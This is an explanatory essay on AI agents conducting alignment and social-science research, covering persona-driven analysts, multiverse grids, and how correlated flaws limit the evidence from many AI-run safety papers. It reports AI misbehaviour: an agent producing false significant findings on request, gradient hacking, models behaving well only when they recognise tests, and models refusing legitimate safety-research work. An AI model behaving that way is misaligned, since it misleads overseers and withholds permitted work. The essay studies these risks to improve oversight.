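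The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, also one of the four analysts. It failed 18% of Sonnet's runs and between 26% and 48% of the runs by each of the other three models. Sonnet may have done sounder work, or the auditor may have been more likely to accept habits like its own, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The audit was still sensitive to the orders to search, failing more than half of the runs with those two personas and 21% to 23% of the runs with the other three.

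Miao and colleagues gave each agent a persona, a short paragraph that stated a belief and ended with an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Stating a belief was enough to reproduce 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views on immigration. The teams estimated how much welfare support changes with each extra percentage point of immigrants. The opposing human teams' estimates differed by 2.8 points, and the agents' differed by 2.0. Part of the agents' gap came from how they measured immigration. Analyses that used the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative results, while analyses that used the number arriving tended to give positive ones. The odds of using arrivals were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

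### Newer models that ignore the persona

Alizadeh and colleagues found that a stated belief barely changed estimates on the same subject. They averaged all the results from each run, but that explains at most part of the finding, because the estimates of Miao's agents had already diverged before any agent chose what to report.

The version of the model probably matters more. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, reran Miao's experiment with the original prompts, on a data file they had rebuilt after finding respondents assigned to the wrong countries. The persona effect reappeared with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Miao and colleagues had used. Thirteen of the 18 anti-immigration agents whose analyses passed review found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With the newer Claude Sonnet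 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its persona. Alizadeh and colleagues also tested models newer than Miao's, but nobody has run those models in Miao's design.

The newer models still tend to produce convenient results when a prompt encourages it. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked for a compelling, defensible finding. The model reported a significant effect in 97 of 99 trials. Their correction involves rerunning the agent on random parts of the data and counting how much more often it picks the same analysis when that analysis looks significant. This reduced false positives to 5% but made real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 points, the corrected test detected an effect in about half of the trials, compared with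 79% for a test chosen in advance.

A commissioner who relies on personas for variety therefore has to check, after every change of model, that they still produce any.

### Why instructed spread is not independent judgement

Even when personas work, whoever writes the prompts determines much of the spread. In Miao's experiment, the average z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) was about −2.3 for the anti-immigration agents and about +1.9 for the pro-immigration agents. With the same data and model, the overall average is −0.2 if there are equal numbers of each, and about −1.3 if there are three anti-immigration agents for every pro-immigration one.

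Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. The personas still disagreed by 0.8 points, compared with 2.0 with the original data. So a large part of the spread can appear even when the data contain no real link.

The more serious problem for correcting a shared offset is that a persona leaves some analytic choices unchanged. A sceptic and a believer might search for different results in the deception study and still both divide by all responses, because neither persona prompt covers refusals. Their average would then carry the same offset as any other run. Their disagreement also can't be used as B, the variance of executors' offsets, in the formula for the effective number of studies, because it reflects how strongly the prompts pushed them, not how far competent analysts differ.

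Personas are more useful as a way of finding options. Miao and colleagues kept every analysis their agents tried, including those from a neutral persona, and 4,392 of them passed AI review. They use this collection to calculate an *m-value*, which measures how unusual a reported result is:

m-value = 2 × the smaller of two shares: analyses with a result at least as high, and analyses with a result at least as low

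If 12% of the analyses gave a result at or below the reported one, the m-value is 0.24, and the result is unremarkable. A very low m-value suggests that somebody searched hard for the result. But the m-value depends on the personas and the model that produced the collection, so it can't detect a default that the agents share. If nearly every agent divides by all responses, a study that does the same will look typical.

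### Listing the options and running them all

Gao and Xiao concluded from their 150-agent pilot that sampling more analysts mostly turns up the same forks in the analysis. In their *agentic multiverse analysis*, they instead ask agents to identify the forks directly. They start with a published paper and its data and code, and divide the work so that no agent checks its own output.

The process starts by reproducing the paper's published estimate. One agent records the paper's main claim, a person reviews that record, and another agent recomputes the estimate. Nothing else begins until the recomputed estimate matches the published one, because an error in the reproduction would make every later comparison meaningless.

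Another agent then lists the options at each fork, including ones it suspects are wrong. It must name the variable, file or formula each option would use, which rules out options that nobody could carry out. The lists contained 138 to 266 options per paper.

A separate agent grades every option as valid, questionable or invalid. It checks whether the option measures what the paper makes claims about, whether the statistics suit the study's design, and whether the option repeats another. It also chooses the method for judging significance. The agent does all this before any estimate from the alternatives exists, so it can't reject an option for producing an unwelcome result. It then selects the four to eight most consequential forks, combines their valid options into a grid of roughly 100 to 250 specifications, and fixes the remaining choices.

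The next agent writes a script that runs the whole grid. If it can't carry out a specification, it has to record the failure instead of substituting something similar. A reviewer then compares the code with the list of options and recomputes three randomly chosen results. Across ten papers, the reviewers found five errors bad enough to make results untrustworthy and about 40 other major errors. For example, one agent had built a placebo test, which should find no effect, in a way that let the real effect influence the result.

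Across the ten papers, the agents listed 1,857 options and graded 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The grids produced 1,755 estimates. Each paper cost $28 to $96 and took two to five hours of agent time.

### Reading a survival rate

Gao and Xiao summarise each grid with a *survival rate*, the share of specifications whose estimate is in the published direction and statistically significant under the chosen method. Their Paper A studies how a policy change affected people's later behaviour. Its grid of 216 specifications gives 191 distinct estimates. All are positive and 58 are significant, so the survival rate is 58/191, or 30%.

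That figure is less informative than its breakdown by how the outcome is defined. Under the published definition, 58% of the estimates remain significant, compared with 2% under an alternative definition. Readers deciding whether to believe the paper's claim of significance can therefore focus on which definition is right.

A survival rate depends on how many versions of each option are in the grid, and it falls when a study has little data, even if the effect is real, so it isn't the probability that a conclusion is true. A high rate can also mislead. In Paper J, 91 of 192 specifications supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the event that was supposed to cause it.

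### Options that nobody lists

If no agent proposes an option, it is never tested, and the finished grid doesn't show that it is missing. This is a concern because none of the pilot's 150 agents tried the relative changes that most human teams preferred.

The grading can also reflect the model's defaults. Claude Opus 5 listed the options and graded them in separate sessions. This stops one agent from defending its own list, but the same model still judges what counts as a valid method.

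To see how much depended on the model, Gao and Xiao had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol repeat the whole process on the same ten papers without seeing the first results. The two models gave the same grade to 221 of the 334 options that both had proposed (66%). They agreed more often about estimation methods (74%) than about what to measure and whom to include (60%). This is a problem for alignment studies, where the definition of deception is likely to matter more than the choice of regression.

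The two models reached the same overall verdict on six papers. The other four had very different survival rates:

| Paper | Claude's grid | GPT-5.6-sol's grid | Main source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% | How to judge significance |
| D (first outcome) | 78% | 0% | How to judge significance |
| H | 0% | 38% | How to judge significance |
| I | 10% | 46% | A control for existing trends |

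On Papers A, D and H, the validator's choice of test mattered more than anything in the grid. A third model, GPT-6-Astra, regraded the options for these papers and was even stricter, accepting none of the proposed tests as a basis for a headline result on A or D. All three models agreed on Paper B, where the disputed question had a textbook answer.

Paper I shows that comparing two models' lists of analysis options can reveal a choice that neither list varies. Claude's grid controlled for existing trends in every specification, while GPT-5.6-sol never proposed that control. The two grids also used different criteria for significance, so the missing control may not explain the whole gap between 10% and 46%. Gao and Xiao recommend pooling the options that several models propose, which takes much less work than having each model run its own study.

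### Twelve versions of the deception result

The same method works on the invented deception study. In that study, false statements fell from 40 to 24 per 100 questions and refusals rose from 10 to 46, but 16 of those 46 refusals were false claims of ignorance. Suppose the grid has three judge models, two thresholds for counting an answer as deceptive (5 or 7 on a 10-point scale) and two exclusion rules (keep refusals in the total, or leave out those that the judge doesn't count as deceptive). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 specifications.

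The judges agree about everything except feigned ignorance, which they score 3, 5 and 8. The table shows the change in the deception rate, in percentage points:

| Judge's score for feigned ignorance | Threshold 7, refusals kept | Threshold 7, refusals left out | Threshold 5, refusals kept | Threshold 5, refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −16 | 0 | −16 | 0 |
| 5 | −16 | 0 | 0 | +13 |
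| 8 | 0 | +13 | 0 | +13 |

The rates rise because feigned ignorance now counts as deception and the other refusals are excluded from the total. The rate goes from 40 out of 90 (44%) to 40 out of 70 (57%).

The claim that training reduces deception by at least 5 points holds in 3 of the 12 specifications (25%), and in none of those that leave out refusals. Averaging the table would give a fall of about 1 point, but that wouldn't show how often the claim holds. Adding two more judges that give feigned ignorance a score of 3 would raise the share of specifications where the claim holds to 7 of 20 (35%), without any new evidence about the model.

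To choose among the 12 specifications, the commissioner has to decide whether it is deceptive to claim ignorance of something one knows, and whether a model should get credit for refusing to answer. A false claim of ignorance fits Chen and colleagues' definition of deception. A validator who applied that definition before seeing the results would therefore remove the six specifications that don't count feigned ignorance as deception, and the claim would hold in none of the remaining six.

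This grid takes little work to run because it reuses saved answers. Three judges each score 200 answers, and the thresholds and exclusion rules need only arithmetic. Forks earlier in the experiment take more work. Comparing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones requires collecting new answers, and comparing five seeds requires training the model five times.

### When one executor is enough

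Running a grid with one model is enough when the important forks are known and the commissioner can say which options answer the question, and it can then remove much of the shared offset. In the earlier example of 25 studies by one executor, suppose the listed forks account for 10 of the offset's variance of 16 and the commissioner settles all of them correctly. The standard error falls from 4.04 to √(6 + 9/25), or 2.52, below the 2.89 from spreading the studies over five model families. The 10 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured what share of the offset in a real alignment study comes from forks that a model can list.

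A second executor is worth adding when the result depends on a judgement about validity on which competent analysts disagree, as in Papers A, D and H. It is also needed when the first model designed the experiment, because a grid built on one set of test questions can't show that the questions missed the kind of lying that matters. Even if all 12 specifications had shown a 16-point fall, the commissioner would still have had to consider whether the three judges were all missing the same thing. If every judge had scored feigned ignorance 3, the threshold would have seemed not to matter, and only a person reading a sample of the refusals would have noticed the problem.

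Sometimes the second executor can be a model from another vendor, or a few researchers who haven't seen the first list, proposing and grading options from a written description of the study without running anything. This also suits a laboratory that can't share its model's answers. The lists may be less complete than Gao and Xiao's, whose agents could inspect the data while they worked, but even a short list can contain an option the first model never considers.

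## Weighing and reporting a body of AI-run studies

Settling the analytic choices in one study improves that study, but developers usually decide whether to deploy a model based on many papers. Their overall judgement can be wrong even if every paper is sound.

### How sound papers can produce a wrong assessment

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute imagine a developer that uses each generation of its AI agents to study the safety of the next. This research produces an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming. Errors in individual papers can make this estimate wrong, and so can a poor method of combining correct papers. In their example of ten papers on scheming, relying on one unproven theory was enough to make the combined evidence misleading.

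The theory in question is the persona selection model, which holds that training mainly selects which of many learned characters a model plays. Replacing the agents with people would not remove that link, because it comes from the research process. Other links come from reviewers' shared biases and from the agents themselves, which may have learned from the same reward model (a model that scores answers during training) and picked up its biases.

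Anthropic has tried a small version of this arrangement. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours building training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best result scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent had used the same audit to choose its data, so a blind spot in the audit would affect both the training and the evidence that the training worked.

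Checking pairs of papers for correlated errors can miss a source of error that all the papers share. Suppose that ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong. In 1% of cases a shared assumption fails and all ten are wrong, in 90% exactly one is wrong, and in the remaining 9% none is. Any two papers are then wrong together 1% of the time, just as if they were independent (0.1 × 0.1). But the chance that all ten are wrong is 1%, compared with one in ten billion if they were independent. The example is contrived, but it shows why a reviewer has to examine the papers' assumptions as well as how often their errors coincide.

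Links can also appear suddenly, for example if a model learns *gradient hacking* (steering its own training to protect its goals) and every paper had ruled that out. Correlations measured on earlier models would not predict this. One reader of the online summary by Bowkis and colleagues compares this to the pricing of structured credit (securities built from many loans) before 2008. Analysts had estimated the correlations from a period when house prices only rose, so each pricing model looked right until conditions changed.

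### Ten favourable papers

An invented example shows how much a shared flaw can matter. Ten papers test whether a model is safe, and all ten get favourable results, each three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, the combined evidence favours safety by 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. A reader who started with even odds would then put the probability that the model is unsafe at about 0.002%.

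Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a shared flaw that makes every paper favourable whatever the truth. An analytic default, such as dividing by all responses, could be such a flaw. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculatively describes another candidate, a general tendency of AI systems to make their work appear successful. With *f* for the probability of the flaw and *n* for the number of papers,

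odds in favour of safety = (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *a*ⁿ) / (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *b*ⁿ)

where *a* is the chance that a paper without the flaw is favourable if the model is safe, and *b* is the chance if it is unsafe. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 1/3, the odds come to 1/0.20001, or about 5 to 1. From even prior odds, the probability that the model is unsafe is about 17%.

The top of the fraction can't exceed 1 and the bottom can't fall below *f*, so the odds can't exceed 1/*f*, however many papers there are. A 20% chance of a flaw limits them to 5 to 1, and a 1% chance to 100 to 1. If the flaw is more likely when the model is unsafe, the limit depends on that higher probability. For example, a model might cause the flaw itself by recognising tests and behaving well in them. If an unsafe model would cause the flaw 40% of the time, the odds can't exceed 2.5 to 1.

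Five to 1 is also the best case, because it assumes that papers without the flaw always give a favourable result for a safe model. The last column of this table uses assumed rates of 90% for a safe model and 30% for an unsafe one.

| Papers, all favourable | Odds if independent | Odds with a 20% chance of a flaw, *a* = 1 | Odds with a 20% chance of a flaw, *a* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
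| 3 | 27 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 243 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 5.0 | 1.5 |

In the last column, adding favourable papers eventually weakens the case for safety. Even a safe model should receive an unfavourable paper now and then, so twenty favourable ones in a row suggest that something is wrong with the papers.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models the same effect in police line-ups. A witness normally picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but in a badly run line-up, every witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are badly run, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is badly run, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues use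 this result to defend a rule of ancient Jewish law that a defendant went free if all the judges condemned him.

A dissenting paper can therefore strengthen the case for safety. With *a* = 0.9, nine favourable papers and one unfavourable one give odds of about 2,800 to 1, because the assumed flaw would have made all ten favourable. This result depends heavily on the flaw making every paper favourable. If it makes each paper favourable 95% of the time, the same ten papers give odds of only about 6 to 1, compared with 3.3 to 1 for ten favourable papers.

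### How likely a shared flaw is

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, analysed a similar problem in estimates of catastrophic risk. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound, so the full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

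Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate how often papers are seriously flawed. In a statistical model of biomedical papers that they cite, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. This range is a lower bound on the share of flawed papers, since many flawed papers never warrant retraction. It also covers only flaws in single papers by people, so it is of little use for estimating how likely a hundred AI-run papers are to share a flaw.

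The 20% in the example is therefore a judgement, and the conclusion depends on it. If it were 1%, the probability that the model is unsafe would be about 1% instead of 17%. Known-answer tests can help narrow the range, but slowly. An executor that correctly identifies all 15 deliberately unsafe models in a test set could still miss nearly 20% of such models. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 models, and even those might not resemble the model being assessed.

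Adding a line of evidence that would not share the flaw is a quicker way to raise the limit on the odds. Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that everything rests on a mistake. In the ten-paper example with *a* = 1, if five papers use one approach and five use another, and each approach independently has a 20% chance of a flaw, the odds rise from 5 to 1 to about 24 to 1 without adding papers. If a flaw in one approach means a 50% chance of a flaw in the other, the odds rise only to about 10 to 1.

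### Replies to the argument

Another reader of the online summary thinks Bowkis and colleagues worry too much about overconfidence and too little about bad evidence. This reader argues that people who know some AI-generated research is poor will trust all of it less. The main harm would then be wasted effort, since millions of AI papers might shift opinion only as much as thousands of human ones, and decision-makers would stay close to their earlier beliefs.

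Readers will probably discount AI-run studies, but the discount has to apply to the whole group, because a shared flaw limits what all the papers together can show. Discounting each paper separately doesn't impose that limit. If a cautious reader treats each of the ten papers as 1.5 times as likely under safety, instead of 3 times, the combined odds are still 58 to 1, and they keep growing with every paper.

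In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) is more optimistic about empirical alignment work, because much of it looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. But in the air-pollution and brain-imaging studies, which are part of that record, researchers found the faulty defaults only after years of publishing results that relied on them. Carlsmith's optimism is therefore better justified for questions that can wait than for a decision to deploy a model next month.

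Chen and colleagues argue that their setting is comparatively safe to automate because fixed benchmarks, not open-ended human judgement, determine whether a method works. This answers the objection for the narrow claim that a method improves a benchmark score. But they acknowledge that the benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves once deployed, and an overall safety assessment has to establish how benchmark results relate to that behaviour.

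A reader who works on verifying physical AI systems argues that engineers can replace part of a vague overall judgement with a number by listing the situations that matter and measuring how many of them the tests covered. The reader concedes that this does not help with combining correlated evidence.

### Mapping or shrinking the evidence

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing *Bayesian belief networks* from safety engineering. These are diagrams that give each claim a probability and use arrows to show which claims depend on which. In the ten-paper example, one box for the shared assumption would have arrows to all ten results, and the calculation would give 5 to 1 automatically. The method is useful for assumptions that somebody has noticed, but if a shared assumption is left out of the diagram, the calculation treats the papers as independent again.

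Reducing the number of papers makes the links easier to trace. An agent could pick out the few most important studies, though the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement of importance. Bowkis and colleagues also propose "compactification", in which an agent runs a few new studies meant to capture the findings of a large collection. The developer scores the new studies by how well a second agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. This would save reviewers a lot of reading, but if the original papers are all wrong in the same direction, new studies that repeat the error will still score well.

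### Combining estimates by executor and family

When the papers estimate the same quantity, such as the fall in deception in percentage points, a *meta-analysis* can combine them into one figure. A standard meta-analysis treats each study as independent. A multilevel one adds a term for every group whose members share an error:

estimate = true effect + error of the model family + error of the executor + run error

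Suppose 25 papers test one training method, and the variances are 6 for families, 4 for executors within a family, and 9 for run errors. All the figures are invented.

| Family | Executors and papers | Average fall in deception | Variance of the family's average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two versions, 10 papers each | 12 | 6 + (4 + 9/10)/2 = 8.45 | 47% |
| B | One version, 4 papers | 5 | 6 + 4 + 9/4 = 12.25 | 32% |
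| C | One version, 1 paper | 4 | 6 + 4 + 9 = 19 | 21% |

Each family's weight is proportional to the inverse of its variance. The combined estimate is a fall of 8.1 points, with a standard error of 2.0. A plain average of the 25 papers gives a fall of 10.6 points, and their spread suggests a standard error of only 0.8. Family A wrote 80% of the papers but gets less than half of the weight, because its papers after the first few add little information.

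Three families are too few to estimate the variances well, so it is safer to repeat the calculation with several plausible values and report how much the answer changes.

The method can't work if every paper comes from family A, because the family's error is then the same in all 20 papers and the data can be used to estimate only the sum of the true effect and that error. Software may estimate the family variance as zero or drop the term, which looks like evidence that the family doesn't matter. The reported standard error would then be about 1.6 points (the square root of 2.45), while the real one is 2.9. Adding more papers from family A doesn't help, so the family variance has to be estimated from known-answer tests or from other questions that several families have studied. Even comparing many families can't detect an error that all AI families share, so the 2.0 in the example is too small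 if such an error exists.

The analyst also needs to know which option each paper chose for the main analytic decisions, since the gap between 12 and 5 may come entirely from how families A and B treat refusals. If all of A's papers treat refusals one way and all of B's another, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of that choice from the effect of the family, so someone has to reanalyze the papers' saved answers both ways.

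### What a research community can arrange

Most of this depends on information that individual papers could supply, and some requires cooperation between laboratories. The costs below are rough extrapolations from the model fees in Gao and Xiao's experiments and the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid researchers.

| Arrangement | Approximate cost | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the executor, version, tools and prompts | Minutes per paper | Authors, if journals and conferences require it |
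| Publish a log of the forks | A few dollars per study, plus time to check it | The executor writes it and the journal or laboratory checks it |
| Rerun common reference tasks with each new model | $600 for 20 analysis tasks with ten runs each; much more if the tasks include training models | A public institute, or several laboratories together |
| Replicate with another vendor's model | About as much as the original, plus adapting the tools | The laboratory or an outside evaluator |
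| Replicate with people | $6,000 in pay for 40 hours | Universities and institutes, with money from funders |

**Disclosure.** *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* calls for authors to disclose the exact prompts behind any AI-generated analysis, "on par with code and data", and prints its own in an appendix. It also names the four models and gives the temperature (1.0) and the limits on each run (250 messages or 60 minutes). A developer that won't publish its prompts or the name of an unreleased model could still share them with an outside reviewer in confidence.

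The same paper shows how to check whether a methods section is complete. The researchers gave AI analysts the written specification of one human team from the red-card project and let them fill in whatever was missing. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, which suggests that the undocumented choices mattered little. For AI-run studies, the analysts in this test should come from a different model family than the original executor. A model from the same family might fill each gap with the same default, and the results would agree even if the methods section had left out an important choice.

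A useful fork log would record the options at each fork, the one taken, whether a person or the executor chose it, and whether the results were already known. Chen and colleagues required something close to this. Before training, each agent wrote a short paper setting out the method's objective, data and settings, and the system froze the text so that nobody could rewrite the reasoning after seeing the result. A monitor rejected papers that omitted a detail needed to reproduce the run. But the papers didn't have to list alternatives to the chosen method, so a reader can't tell where a different executor might have chosen differently.

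Journals and conferences are well placed to check such logs. *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?* argues that they should use validated AI tools to run basic checks centrally, including whether the code reproduces the results and whether test data have leaked into training. These checks would confirm that a log is accurate but not that the choices it records were right, because a reproducible study can still contain a poor default.

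Someone also has to compare logs across papers. One reader of the summary by Bowkis and colleagues has been building an interface that shows which assumptions and datasets several projects share, so that when a dataset has a fault, users can immediately see which projects are in doubt. The reader has not yet found a version good enough to use instead of an ordinary AI-agent workflow, so the main burden may be on researchers' time and patience.

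**Common reference tasks.** National measurement institutes have long compared their results by measuring the same object, such as a standard weight, and publishing how far each result lies from a reference value. AI executors could do the same with a fixed set of studies. A common score in laboratory comparisons is

score = (executor's result − reference value) / √(executor's margin² + reference margin²)

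where each margin is half the width of a 95% interval. A score beyond 1 in either direction means that the stated margins don't explain the difference. If a task contains a fall in deception of 10 points, known to within 1 point, and an executor reports 16 points give or take 3, its score is 6/√10, or 1.9. Its margin is therefore too narrow, its result is biased, or both.

Results from many families on the same tasks would also make it possible to estimate the variance between families, which a meta-analysis of one family's papers cannot do. The organisers would have to keep the tasks private and regularly replace some of them, because later models might otherwise learn the answers in training.

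The UK AI Security Institute has run a comparison with a similar structure. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models, one of them a pre-release version, frequently refused to engage with the work. Although the test looked for sabotage rather than analytic defaults, it shows that an outside institute can give several models the same tasks, sometimes before release. Refusals could also be a problem for reference tasks, because an average over completed studies would leave out those a model declined to do.

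**Reserved replications.** In the ten-paper example with *a* = 1, an eleventh favourable paper from the same family leaves the odds at 5 to 1. If a favourable replication is free of the shared flaw and as informative as each original paper was supposed to be, it raises the odds to 15 to 1 and lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 17% to 6%. The replicators should start from the research question, because reusing the original code would repeat its analytic choices. A good example of replication by another vendor's model is Gao and Xiao's second run of their ten-paper project, which used an OpenAI model.

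A fixed percentage of the budget would pay for very few human replications, because agents are so cheap. In Chen and colleagues' study, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 in model fees. One hundred such runs would cost $96,000, and 5% of that would pay a researcher for 32 hours. A funder would do better to specify a number of replications, perhaps one for each claim that a deployment decision depends on and a few more for claims drawn at random. Someone outside the laboratory should draw the random claims, and the laboratory should agree beforehand to publish the results whatever they are.
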